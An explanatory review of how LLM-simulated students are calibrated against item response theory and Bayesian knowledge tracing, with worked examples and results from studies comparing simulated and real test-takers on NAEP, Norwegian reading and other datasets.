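# Calibrating LLM-simulated humans against psychometric models of real populations

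## Simulated people and the models used to measure real ones

Simulated people, or simulators, are computer programs that stand in for real people by answering questions, making mistakes and taking part in lessons. Researchers increasingly build them from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One way is to give a general-purpose model a persona prompt, an instruction to play someone, such as an average fourth-grade student. Another is to train the model further on records of what real people did, which produces a fine-tuned simulator.

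A simulator is useful only so far as it resembles the people it simulates, and fluent writing is poor evidence that it does. Two families of statistical models provide better evidence. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, separates a person's ability from a question's difficulty. Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), which comes from tutoring software, tracks a learner's grasp of a skill from one exercise to the next. Calibration means both agreement between simulated and real people in the quantities that such models measure and the process of achieving it.

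### What simulators are for

Before a test question, or item, counts towards anybody's score, test makers need to know how hard it is. They normally run a pilot, in which a sample of the intended test-takers answers the item. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that pilots can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, and replaces the sample with a simulated classroom. A language model answers each mathematics question many times, in the role of a fourth-, eighth- or twelfth-grade student at one of four proficiency levels. The mix of levels roughly follows the national pattern (25% below basic, 35% basic, 25% proficient, 15% advanced), and the share of correct answers shows how hard the question is for the simulated class. Another method is to ask a model to judge how hard a question looks, and *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*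 (2026) treats the two methods as complementary.

Developers of tutoring software have a similar need. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) describes language models as "proxy students" on which developers can test a tutor's features quickly and repeatedly. The idea is older than language models. *Methods for Evaluating Simulated Learners* (Koedinger, Matsuda and colleagues, 2015) called it a "crash test" for instruction.

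Simulators also supply the reward when developers train a tutor by reinforcement learning, a method in which a model tries different actions and shifts towards those that score well. *StudentSim* (2026) does this with chess. In one set-up, the language model GPT-5.4 plays the student. It reads the tutor's advice and picks a revised move, and the quality of that move becomes the tutor's reward. In another, a purpose-trained simulator plays the student. *PEARL* (2026) uses a controllable student simulator to train a tutor that teaches by asking questions. This use relies on the simulator most heavily, because what the tutor learns to do depends on how the simulator reacts.

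Simulation is tempting partly because records of real learners are scarce. Good estimates require many people. Cook and Eignor (1991), in *IRT Equating Methods*, reported that the SAT, the American college admissions test, typically used 2,500 to 3,000 examinees per item at that time. The sample must also represent the target population, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*. In addition, adaptive tests and online courses constantly need new items.

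Tutoring records are even harder to obtain. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, list several obstacles: the cost of expert annotation, the difficulty of getting lasting access to classrooms or company platforms, and privacy rules that stop researchers from sharing the data they collect. Logs also often omit the teaching materials, so researchers cannot tell what a student had seen before answering. Public data have gaps too. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government testing programme, publishes the percentage of students who chose each option on an item, but not individual students' answers. The data for each item cover only students in the grade for which it was written.

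Before language models, researchers built simulated students from explicit rules. One such program, SimStudent, learned its rules for solving equations from worked steps and yes-or-no feedback. Researchers could inspect its errors and compare them with those of real students, but programs of this type required a lot of manual work to build and performed poorly on open-ended subjects.

Language models removed most of the work of building simulated learners by hand, but they introduced what Yuan and colleagues call the competence paradox. Developers train these models to be broadly capable, then ask them to act like someone who knows only part of the material. The model cannot "unknow" the rest, so its expert knowledge can show up in a novice's answers. The field also has a weak record of validation. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla,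 2025) cites an earlier review which found that almost half of the simulated-learner studies from 2010 to 2019 offered no formal validation. As with crash tests, Koedinger and colleagues wrote, conclusions from simulated learners extend reliably to people only when the simulation is an accurate model of student learning. None of the examples they gave had yet led to the ideal follow-up, a randomised experiment with students.

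### Item response theory

The simplest IRT model is the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960. It gives each person one number, the ability θ, and each item one number, the difficulty b, on the same scale. The chance of a correct answer depends only on the distance between them:

P(correct) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

A person of ability 0 has a 27% chance of success on an item of difficulty 1, because the exponent is −1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 0.37 / 1.37 is about 0.27. An item's difficulty in this model is the ability at which half of people answer it correctly, so a person of ability 1 has a 50% chance on the same item. At ability 2 the chance is 73%. Each additional unit of ability, called a logit, multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7.

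The Rasch model assumes that every item separates people of high and low ability equally sharply. Real items differ in this, so the two-parameter model gives each one a discrimination, a, which multiplies the distance between ability and difficulty, making the exponent a(θ − b). Suppose an item of difficulty 1 has a discrimination of 2. A person at ability 0 succeeds 12% of the time, and a person at ability 2 succeeds 88% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 38% and 62%, so the item separates the two people much less sharply.

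On multiple-choice questions, even someone with no idea of the answer will sometimes pick the right option. The three-parameter model accounts for this by adding a floor below which the chance of success does not fall, which *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* (2021) calls a pseudo-guessing parameter. If c is the floor and P is the two-parameter probability, the new probability is c + (1 − c)P. With four options and a floor of 0.25, the person who had a 27% chance under the Rasch model has a 45% chance. Difficulty also no longer marks the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. At θ = b, the chance on this item is 62.5%.

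According to *Item Response Theory*, a review by Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), these models assume that people respond independently of one another and that a person's answers are independent of each other once ability is known. The first assumption is less obviously true of five hundred outputs from one language model than of five hundred children. The basic models also place everyone on a single ability scale, but two students at the same point can know different things. Zhou and colleagues make this objection to prompts that specify only a level, such as "a below-average student".

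### Bayesian knowledge tracing

IRT in its usual form takes ability as fixed for the length of a test. Tutoring software needs a model of change, and Albert Corbett and John Anderson proposed BKT for this in the mid-1990s. It supposes that at any moment a learner either has mastered a skill or has not. Nobody can observe this directly, so the model keeps a running probability of mastery and revises it after every answer. Four parameters govern the revision:

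- initial mastery, the chance that the learner already has the skill before the first exercise;
- learning, the chance that a learner without the skill acquires it between one exercise and the next;
- guess, the chance of answering correctly without the skill;
- slip, the chance of answering wrongly with it.

Suppose initial mastery is 0.3, learning 0.1, guess 0.2 and slip 0.1, and the learner answers the first exercise correctly. There are two ways in which this could have happened. The learner had the skill and did not slip, which has probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, or lacked the skill and guessed, which has probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Bayes' rule takes the first as a share of the total:

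0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) ≈ 0.66

The learning step then moves a tenth of the remaining 0.34 probability that the learner lacks the skill over to mastery, which raises the mastery estimate to about 0.69. A wrong answer would have lowered the estimate to about 0.05, and the learning step would then have raised it to about 0.15.

The increase from 0.30 to 0.66 reflects a revised estimate of a learner who has stayed the same, and only the last 0.03 represents learning. A simulator that gets answers right because it already knew them can therefore produce BKT estimates similar to those of one that is being taught successfully.

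The same parameters predict a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of practice opportunities. A group of learners with these values should answer 41% of first exercises correctly, 46% of second ones and 58% of fifth ones. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes many extensions, including a forgetting parameter (in the standard model, learners never lose a skill) and separate guess and slip values for each item. The standard model has no student-specific or item-specific parameters, as *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) points out, so it describes how a skill grows across a group but not how items within that skill differ in difficulty.

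### Fitting the models and linking their scales

Researchers estimate the parameters from response data, usually a table with a row for each person, a column for each item and a 1 or 0 in each cell. For IRT, the most common method today is marginal maximum likelihood, as described by Chen and colleagues. Under the Rasch model, a person of ability 0 has a probability of 0.50 × 0.73, or about 0.37, of getting an item of difficulty 0 right and an item of difficulty 1 wrong. A real person's ability is unknown, so the method averages the probability of their answers over the assumed spread of ability in the population, usually a bell curve. It does this for everyone, multiplies the results, and searches for the item parameters that make the product as large as possible. The expectation maximisation algorithm carries out this search in rounds. In each round, it works out which abilities are plausible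 for each person given the current item parameters, then improves the item parameters given those abilities.

BKT is fitted in much the same way, except that the hidden variable is mastery rather than ability. The library *pyBKT* (2021) starts from trial parameters and computes, for every learner and every exercise, the probability that the learner had already mastered the skill. It averages those probabilities to get the next set of parameters, then repeats both steps. Pradhan and colleagues use Bayesian methods, which return a range for each parameter, partly because quite different values can sometimes explain the same data equally well. BKT parameters are probabilities, so learning rates from simulated and human logs are at least in the same units.

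IRT abilities have no such natural units. Cook and Eignor show that multiplying every ability and difficulty by A and adding B, while dividing every discrimination by A, leaves the product a(θ − b) unchanged, so every predicted probability stays the same. No amount of response data can distinguish the two scales, so software has to set the scale by convention, usually by giving the group that supplied the data a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

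This is harmless for one group, but it can erase the finding when real and simulated people are compared. For example, real students might have mean ability 0 and standard deviation 1 on the human scale, while simulated students have mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The simulated students are far too able and too much alike, but fitting the two groups separately can hide both differences.

- If each fit sets its own mean to 0 and leaves the spread free, both groups appear to have average ability 0. An item that real students place at difficulty 1 moves to −1 in the simulated data. The whole shift in ability has turned into easier items.
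- If each fit also forces the standard deviation to 1, the two ability distributions look identical. The same item now sits at −2, and its discrimination has halved.

Comparing difficulties afterwards may not reveal the problem. For example, items at −1, 0 and 1 on the human scale could come out at −6, −4 and −2 on the simulated one, and the correlation between the two sets would still be 1, because correlation ignores shifts and stretches. Identical abilities and perfectly correlated difficulties would then make the simulator look accurate even though it is nothing like the class. In the extreme case, where one model answers one prompt hundreds of times, there may be no stable differences in ability at all, only the randomness with which the model picks its words. Forcing the spread of abilities to 1 would then push the discriminations towards zero, so near-zero discriminations would be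 the sign of this fault.

Linking puts the two fits on a common scale. The simplest method takes the items that both groups answered and finds the stretch and shift that give their difficulties the same mean and standard deviation in both fits. In an example from Cook and Eignor, 20 shared items have mean 0.76 and standard deviation 1.06 in one fit, and 0.43 and 0.97 in the other. Multiplying the second set by 1.09 and adding 0.29 brings it onto the first scale. They advise that shared items make up at least a fifth of a test. Simulated and real students can answer all the same questions, and the stretch and shift then describe how the simulated group compares with the real one. In the imaginary case above, the stretch is 0.5 and the shift is 2, which are the simulated group's true spread and mean.

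A more direct route is to keep the scale fixed by holding the item parameters at the values estimated from real people and fitting only the abilities of the simulated ones. Srivatsa and colleagues did this with 489 NAEP items. They converted the proportion p of students who answered an item correctly into a difficulty with the approximation b ≈ log((1 − p)/p), which gives about 1 when 27% succeed. They set the student population to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and estimated the ability of each of 11 language models on that scale. An ability of 0 is at the 50th percentile of students, and an ability of 1 is at about the 84th. The approximation treats every student as having ability 0, which pulls difficulties slightly towards 0. When abilities have a standard deviation of 1, about 30% of students answer an item of difficulty 1 correctly, and the formula gives 0.83.

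Fixed item values are safe only if the items work the same way in the new group. When an item is harder for one group than for another, even among people of equal ability, psychometricians call this differential item functioning. Robitzsch (2024), in *Bias and Linking Error in Fixed Item Parameter Calibration*, measured its effect on artificial data from a 15-item test by shifting each item's difficulty at random for the new group. With shifts of typical size 0.6 and an unlimited number of examinees, the estimated mean was too low by only 0.02 on average and the estimated standard deviation by only 0.04. But single estimates of the mean typically missed by 0.16, and more examinees could not reduce that error, because it came from the small number of items. Simulated examinees are easy to generate by the thousand, but doing so doesn't solve this problem. Where such shifts are likely, Robitzsch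 prefers to estimate the items separately in each group and link afterwards.

Language models may well be a worse case than Robitzsch's, since their shifts need not be small or average out to zero. If fractions are very easy for a model and word problems are hard, its single ability estimate will depend on how many of each the test contains.

### Five things that calibration can mean

A claim that simulated students are "well calibrated" can refer to at least five different agreements.

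- Average ability: the simulated group has the same mean θ as the real one, on the human scale. Zhou and colleagues attribute the usual failure to training, which rewards models for correct answers and so produces examinees who are too strong.
- Spread of ability: the simulated group contains weak and strong members in the same proportions. Its typical failure is a class that is too uniform.
- Item difficulty: the same questions are hard for both groups. This has a weak form, in which the order of the items agrees, and a strong form, in which the values agree as well.
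- Choice of errors: simulated people who get an item wrong get it wrong in the way real people do. In a multiple-choice item they pick the same distractors, or wrong options. Yuan and colleagues ask for more than matching percentages: a simulator with a given misconception, a stable wrong idea, should apply it across all the problems where it is relevant.
- Change with practice: accuracy rises at the human rate over repeated exercises. One check, which Koedinger and colleagues proposed for rule-based learners, is to run a whole simulated class through a tutoring system and lay its average learning curve over that of a human class.

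How much each kind of agreement matters depends on what the simulator is used for. Someone piloting test items mainly needs item difficulty to be accurate, and can use a simulator that never learns. An adaptive tutor requires simulated students who learn as real ones do, which is why Yuan and colleagues separate simulating performance at one moment from simulating learning over time.

A simulated class can match the mean score of a real one without matching its spread of ability. In an invented class of 100 students, half have ability −1 and half have ability 1, and they take a test of 20 items, all of difficulty 0. Under the Rasch model, the weaker half averages 5.4 correct answers and the stronger half 14.6, so the class averages 10. A simulated class in which everyone has ability 0 also averages 10, but it contains no struggling students.

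Suppose the developer fixes this, so that the simulated class also has two halves with the right abilities. The class then takes a new test with ten fraction problems that most real students get wrong and ten whole-number problems that most get right. Most simulated students get the fraction problems right and the whole-number problems wrong. Their total scores can still match the real ones exactly. Because the Rasch model estimates ability from the total score alone, their estimated abilities will then match too, even with item difficulties fixed at the values estimated from real students. The mean and spread of ability will be correct even though the relative difficulty of the two kinds of problem is reversed.

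Suppose the difficulties match too, and 30 students in each class solve the equation 4x − 2 = 5. Beginners in algebra often subtract 2 from both sides instead of adding it, an error that Koedinger and colleagues describe. Of the 70 real students who fail, 50 choose the resulting distractor, x = 3/4. The simulated students who fail are spread evenly over the three wrong options. A model fitted to right and wrong marks cannot capture this difference, but a teacher deciding what to explain next would notice it immediately.

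A real and a simulated class that match on every measure so far may still learn at different rates, and practice can reveal the difference. Suppose both start a new skill with the BKT values used earlier (initial mastery 0.3, guess 0.2 and slip 0.1), but real students learn at a rate of 0.1 per exercise and simulated ones at 0.5. Both classes score 41% on the first exercise, and no test given that day could tell them apart. By the fifth exercise, the real class scores 58% and the simulated class 87%. A tutor tuned on the simulated class might reasonably move on after four exercises, when only 4% of simulated students still lack the skill, but 46% of real students would still lack it at that point.

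## Test-score comparisons: do simulated people have human levels and spread of ability?

The most direct way to check a simulated class is to give it a test that real students have taken and compare the scores. General-purpose models playing ordinary students usually score too high. Even when their average is right, their scores tend to vary too little.

### Average ability on American school tests

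Srivatsa and colleagues placed 11 models on the ability scale of American students, using 249 mathematics and 240 reading items from NAEP, all text-only multiple-choice questions for grades 4, 8 and 12. The plain prompt contained only the question and, for reading, the passage. Three other prompts instructed the model to act as an average student in the relevant grade. The simplest gave only this instruction. Another also instructed the model to make its reasoning, knowledge and mistakes fit the grade. The most detailed one instructed the model to consider whether an average student would get the question right and, if not, to give that student's most likely wrong answer.

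With the plain prompt, strong models scored far above the average student. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, reached at least the 96th percentile on all three mathematics tests. Random guessing scores between the 1st and 7th percentiles, depending on the test. Some weaker models came close to average, but only in subjects they were bad at. Llama 2 13B scored between the 49th and 64th percentiles in mathematics and above the 80th in reading. Qwen2.5-Math, which specialises in mathematics, scored at the 98th percentile or higher in mathematics and between the 37th and 72nd in reading.

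The table gives percentiles for five of the models, first with the plain prompt and then with an instruction to play an average student. The target is 50.

| Model | Maths, grade 4 | Maths, grade 8 | Maths, grade 12 | Reading, grade 4 | Reading, grade 8 | Reading, grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 64 → 59 | 44 → 49 | 64 → 58 | 94 → 68 | 85 → 69 | 84 → 56 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 89 → 45 | 71 → 12 | 80 → 46 | >99 → 62 | 98 → 66 | 68 → 43 |
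| Qwen2.5-7B | >99 → 19 | 99 → 23 | 96 → 30 | 98 → 5 | 98 → 8 | 78 → 30 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | >99 → 75 | >99 → 94 | 99 → 98 | >99 → 25 | 95 → 53 | 65 → 59 |
| o3-mini | 99 → 98 | 99 → >99 | 95 → 99 | 99 → >99 | 99 → 98 | 87 → 87 |

The instruction hardly affected o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In grade 4 reading, it moved Qwen2.5-7B from the 98th percentile to the 5th, well past the target of the 50th. With the instruction, LearnLM-1.5-Pro, which Google tuned for teaching, scored below average in grade 4 reading and near the top in grade 12 mathematics. Across all 11 models and six tests, the average distance from the 50th percentile fell from about 36 points to about 27. The most detailed prompt moved scores the most, though not always closer to the 50th percentile.

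Srivatsa and colleagues conclude that no pairing of model and prompt matches the average student across subjects and grades. How much this matters depends on how close a match the user needs. They suggest that a usable stand-in should score within one logit of the grade average, which is between the 16th and 84th percentiles on their scale. (Their paper gives the range as 7th to 93rd, but that corresponds to 1.5 logits.) By that loose standard, Mistral-7B and Llama 2 70B pass all six tests when given a grade instruction, and Mistral-7B never scores above the 69th percentile.

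But nobody could have picked those two without the human data that a simulator is supposed to replace. Mistral-7B was already close to average in mathematics without any instruction, and it did best with the shortest grade prompt in mathematics and the most detailed one in reading.

### How firm the percentiles are

Without individual students' answers, Srivatsa and colleagues had to make assumptions that they could not check.

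One is the shortcut for item difficulty, which pulls difficulties towards 0. For an item that 20% of students answer correctly, it gives 1.39 instead of about 1.65. A model that got half of such items right would rank at the 92nd percentile with the shortcut and at the 95th without it. On easy items, the shortcut ranks the model too high instead of too low. Both errors are small compared with the gaps in the table.

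The assumed spread of student ability matters more. In the Rasch model every item has a discrimination of 1, so the spread in logits is a property of the students, not just a choice of units. Researchers can estimate it from individual answers but not from percentages. Srivatsa and colleagues set the standard deviation to 1. If it were 1.5, a model with an ability of 1.5 logits would be at the 84th percentile instead of the 93rd. The strongest models would still be far above average, but the distances in between are less certain than the paper's decimals suggest.

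The tests are also short. With 61 items (grade 12 mathematics), the standard error of an ability estimate is at least 0.26 logits, so a model of exactly average ability could easily score at the 40th or the 60th percentile. Some of the apparent matches and near-matches are probably luck.

### A right average with the wrong spread

In that comparison, each model gave one set of answers per prompt and counted as a single student, so spread could not be measured. An earlier experiment by Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, did examine spread. It collected 150 sets of answers to 20 College Algebra questions on linear equations from each of six models. The models are now old, and the prompt contained the questions but no persona, so the results show how much a model varies without being prompted to. At least 99 American undergraduates had answered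 each question. Liu and colleagues fixed the item difficulties at the values estimated from the students' answers and estimated the models' abilities on that scale.

The students had a mean ability of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.98. GPT-4 had the same mean, but its standard deviation was 0.31. The other models' means ranged from −1.81 for Llama 2 to 0.37 for Llama 3, and every model's standard deviation was between 0.29 and 0.58.

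Even those figures may overstate how much the simulated students differ. Twenty Rasch items measure ability with a standard error of at least 0.45 logits, so one examinee of fixed ability who took the test 150 times could produce a spread of roughly this size by chance.

In a normally distributed population with the students' mean and spread, about 15% of people have an ability below −1. If the mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation falls to 0.4, the share drops to 0.6%. A course of 200 students would then have about one struggling student instead of about 31. A developer testing a tutor on the narrower group would almost never see how it handles the people who most need help.

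Zhou and colleagues point out a related problem for test makers. When nearly every simulated examinee gets the easy items right, the answers contain little information about how easy those items are. A high mean and a narrow spread both make this worse.

Liu and colleagues tried to restore the spread of ability by mixing models. They matched each of 50 real students to the most similar simulated respondent and noted which model had produced it. GPT-3.5 supplied 36% of the matches, and Llama 2, by far the weakest model, apparently supplied about 30%. (The paper gives 3%, but the shares add up to 100% only if the figure is 30%.) The researchers then drew 100 simulated respondents in those proportions.

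The mixture's abilities looked more like the students', but the item difficulties estimated from it were still inaccurate. The typical error was 1.78 logits, only slightly better than the 1.90 for GPT-3.5 alone. Fifty real students gave an error of 0.55, but their answers were also part of the benchmark, which favours them in this comparison. Adding 50 resampled model respondents to the 50 students improved the item ordering slightly (the rank correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93), but the error in the difficulties rose to 0.71 because the combined group was weaker on average. The mixture also needs real students at the start, to set its proportions.

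*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* describes a 2024 experiment by Park and colleagues in which a different mixture did worse. Models of different sizes and families stood in for examinees of different abilities on a database course, and the resulting question difficulties had a correlation of only 0.35 with those from real students.

Another way to widen the spread is to write different personas for one model. In the simulated classrooms of Acquaye and colleagues, prompts for four proficiency levels produced differences in ability in the right order, from below basic to advanced. But the ability scale came from simulated answers alone, so it cannot show whether a simulated below-basic student is as weak as a real one.

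*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) used a human scale, but for questionnaires about PCs and mobile devices rather than a test of ability. In every condition, the standard deviation of the simulated respondents was 0.64 to 0.75 times the human one, and the missing spread was mainly at the extremes. Adding relevant facts to the personas raised the use of the lowest answer category to only about 1.3%, less than a tenth of the human rate. Part of the problem was that the model tended to choose "not really" over "not at all" when a persona did not use something at all.

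The usual check on the quality of a questionnaire missed this completely. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistently a set of k questions measures one thing, is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

In the simulated data, the numerator and denominator of that fraction were both about half their human values, so the ratio barely changed. Alpha was about 0.94, within 0.02 of the human value. A high reliability coefficient therefore doesn't show that a simulated group has a realistic spread.

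### Norwegian schoolchildren and the ceiling

Newer models have not fixed the problem. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) used 71,789 answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 gave to 750 reading questions on 156 texts. They split the pupils into two halves by class. For each pupil in one half, a simulator answered the same questions, prompted to act as a typical fifth-grader and reminded that the student might not always be right. They compared the other half with the first to measure how much two groups of real pupils differ.

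The last column of the table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each group's distribution of scores and the pupils'. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The pupils' mean accuracy was 0.687.

| Group | Mean accuracy | Distance from pupils' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Other half of the pupils | 0.661 | 0.006 |
| Random guessing | 0.378 | 0.518 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.956 | 0.634 |
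| GPT-5.4 | 0.974 | 0.732 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.985 | 0.773 |

All six models in the experiment had a mean accuracy between 0.956 and 0.985, and the most accurate models differed most from the children. Balog and Bakken tried translating the prompt into Norwegian for two of the models, and it made almost no difference.

Random guessing came closer to the children's scores than any leading model did, but that doesn't make it a good model of a child. Each pupil answered about 30 questions. For someone with a 38% chance of getting each question right, luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. At 97% it gives about 3, because scores can't go much higher. Guessers' scores are spread widely enough to overlap with those of the weaker pupils, while the simulators' scores are bunched near 100%.

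Some of the missing spread also comes from the design. All 1,198 simulated pupils came from the same prompt for a typical fifth-grader, while the real pupils came from three grades, so the simulated scores would be expected to vary less. The design does not explain the high average, because a typical fifth-grader does not get 97% on this test.

Balog and Bakken address this by limiting what the model can see. The model first reads the text and writes down at most four facts. The program then removes the text, and the model answers from those facts alone, as a child with limited working memory might. With Llama 3.3 70B, this brought mean accuracy to within 0.037 of the pupils' and cut the distance between the distributions from 0.679 to 0.093. GPT-5.4 improved less, to a gap in mean accuracy of 0.129 and a distance of 0.188.

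Keeping four randomly chosen facts from a list of twelve worked about as well as keeping the four most important, which suggests that the effect comes mostly from limiting the number of facts. Balog and Bakken do not claim that children read this way. The method also requires a text that can be withheld from the model, so it can't remove knowledge the model already has, such as how to solve 4x − 2 = 5.

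### Why capable models make poor weak students

The competence paradox is one explanation. Yuan and colleagues argue that a model cannot "unknow" what a novice has yet to learn. They want developers to specify what a simulated learner knows, what it doesn't know and which misconceptions it has. Outside those gaps, the learner should perform at its stated level, without expert shortcuts or random errors. Zhou and colleagues do part of this by giving each simulated examinee a profile of skills. The paper by Yuan and colleagues is conceptual and contains no experiments, so the evidence has to come from other work.

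*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave 21 models questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the SAT, with and without an instruction to play a weak student. The instruction typically changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and on the medical questions 12 of the 21 models scored higher when playing weak students. The prompts deliberately gave little detail about what a weak student is like. This may be one reason why the ability levels separated better in Acquaye and colleagues' simulated classrooms, which used fuller descriptions and mostly smaller models.

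More detail does not reliably solve the problem, though. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) compared several ways of simulating students with different profiles on SAT algebra questions. With three models, accuracy under the baseline methods stayed within 14 points of the ceiling for every profile. In the paper's proposed method, a separate record of what the student has mastered, rather than the language model, determines with some randomness whether the answer will be right.

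Other results show that "cannot" is too strong. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to answer 100 school mathematics problems in the role of a weak student. The prompt described the student at length, including poor arithmetic, low confidence and careless errors. OpenAI's o1 got 99% right in every condition, although its written reasoning changed to suit the role. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from its usual 99% to 74% with the description. It scored 93% when the prompt also included an example of a weak student's answer, and 27% when it had to review and revise its answers to fit the role better.

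So Claude could give wrong answers on request, and so could Qwen2.5-7B, which fell to the 5th percentile in reading. But these prompts did not control how many answers were wrong. Balog and Bakken tried specifying a figure, with a prompt for a below-average reader who gets 65% to 70% of questions right. Llama 3.3 70B did not follow this instruction and stayed 0.277 away from the pupils' mean, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came within 0.073.

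The evidence therefore supports a weaker form of the paradox, in which a capable model does not reliably suppress its knowledge. In a tutoring conversation, the same knowledge can appear in a supposed novice's explanations. Even if a model that could answer every question reliably followed instructions to get some wrong, it would still have to predict which ones the student would get wrong. The most detailed prompt in Srivatsa and colleagues' experiment depends on this prediction.

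### What a matching score leaves open

To show how little a matching score can mean, Balog and Bakken built a simulator that takes the near-perfect answers from the ordinary fifth-grader prompt and randomly changes correct ones to wrong ones until the average matches the pupils'. The gap in mean accuracy was 0.001. With Llama 3.3 70B, the distance between the score distributions was 0.102, almost as small as the 0.093 for the simulator with limited memory, so scores alone barely distinguish the two simulators.

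But random changes carry no information about which questions are hard. The rank correlation between the questions' difficulty for this simulator and for the real pupils was only 0.07, compared with 0.30 for the simulator with limited memory and 0.85 between the two halves of the real pupils. Neither the average nor the spread of scores would have revealed this mismatch in difficulty. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* contains a similar case, in which a comparison method had the right error rate for each type of student but put the errors in the wrong places.

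Test scores also don't show which wrong answers students choose. In the simulated classrooms of Acquaye and colleagues, the most popular wrong option matched that of real students on only 31% to 47% of items, depending on the model, compared with 20% to 25% expected by chance. A single test with no teaching also can't show how fast anyone learns.

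## Item statistics: are the same questions hard for simulated and real people?

Simulated difficulties can be in exactly the right order and still have badly wrong values. Suppose a simulator places every item 2 units too low on the ability scale. The simulated and real difficulties have a correlation of 1, but an item of difficulty 0, which an average person gets right half the time, is now at −2, and the Rasch model predicts that this person will get it right 88% of the time. Ability estimates will also be wrong. An average student gets half of such items right, but scoring that student with the simulated difficulties gives an ability of −2, which is about the 2nd percentile.

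Most studies report a correlation, which measures agreement in order (rank agreement) or something close to it, but not agreement in values (absolute agreement).

### How much a correlation is worth

If difficulties follow a bell curve, a correlation of r means that the simulator puts two randomly chosen items in the right order with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A coin toss gets 50%. A correlation of 0.4 gives 63%, and 0.8 gives 80%.

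The average squared error in the difficulties has three parts:

(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2 × (product of the standard deviations) × (1 − r)

The first two terms are the shift and the stretch, and they can be large. In the algebra experiment by Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5's item difficulties had a correlation of 0.83 with the students' but a typical error of 1.90 units.

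A test maker who has real answers to some of the items can estimate and remove the shift and the stretch, but not the disorder. After the best possible correction of this kind, the typical error is √(1 − r²) times the error from giving every item the average difficulty. That factor is 0.60 at r = 0.8 and 0.92 at r = 0.4, so a simulator with a correlation of 0.4 is hardly more useful for predicting difficulty values than no simulator.

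### Psychometric alignment

In an early systematic comparison, *Psychometric Alignment*, He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024) fitted the Rasch model separately to answers from people and from language models. Their measure was the correlation between the two sets of item difficulties.

The first test of the measure used artificial students. Two groups of 200 with the same spread of ability gave a correlation of 0.95 on a 50-item test, which was below 1 only because of sampling error. The correlation was still 0.95 when one group was one logit weaker and half as varied in ability. The measure ignores ability by design, so it can't detect a simulated class that is far too strong. But when ten of the 50 items had different difficulties in the two groups, the correlation fell to 0.81, so a study that reports 0.8 as a success may have mismatches on a similar scale.

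The real data came from three sources. Eedi, a British online learning platform, supplied answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions, mostly from 11- and 12-year-olds. Wordbank supplied parents' reports of which words their children, aged 16 to 30 months, could say. The language app Duolingo supplied vocabulary results from English speakers learning Spanish. Each model played individual people from these datasets, using a persona prompt that gave details such as age and sex and some of the person's earlier answers. With one prompt, the model only had to answer. With another, it first had to consider whether the person could solve the problem, and with the most structured prompt, it also had to give a plausible wrong answer if the person would struggle.

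The table shows each model's best correlation across the prompts, next to the correlation between separate samples of real people.

| Test | Real people | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Eedi) | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| First words (Wordbank) | 0.97 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Spanish vocabulary (Duolingo) | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

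Every model fell well short of the human figure. In mathematics, the most structured prompt wording raised GPT-3.5's figure from 0.31 to 0.58. Adding more personal characteristics to the persona did not help further.

Llama 8B beat the larger Llama model on two of the three tests and lost clearly on the third. GPT-4 did poorly on all three, although He-Yueya and colleagues tried only one prompt per test with it because of the cost. They suggest that the training that makes large models more capable may also make them worse at imitating people. Strong models also give few wrong answers, which leaves little data for estimating difficulty, and this probably contributes to the poor results. With the plain persona prompt, GPT-3.5's answers on Wordbank varied so little that the researchers could not fit the Rasch model.

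He-Yueya and colleagues also trained three small models on records of real people and tested them on new people and new items. Training beat the best prompt only on Wordbank, where the trained simulator was about as informative as testing 10 to 20 real children. The researchers suspect that Wordbank's new words resembled its training words more closely than the new questions in the other datasets resembled theirs.

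### Simulated classrooms

Acquaye and colleagues found higher correlations when they used ten open models to simulate classrooms of students answering 631 NAEP mathematics questions. The share of simulated students who answered a question correctly correlated with the real share at 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12. By the formula above, a simulator with a correlation of 0.82 puts about 81% of question pairs in the right order of difficulty.

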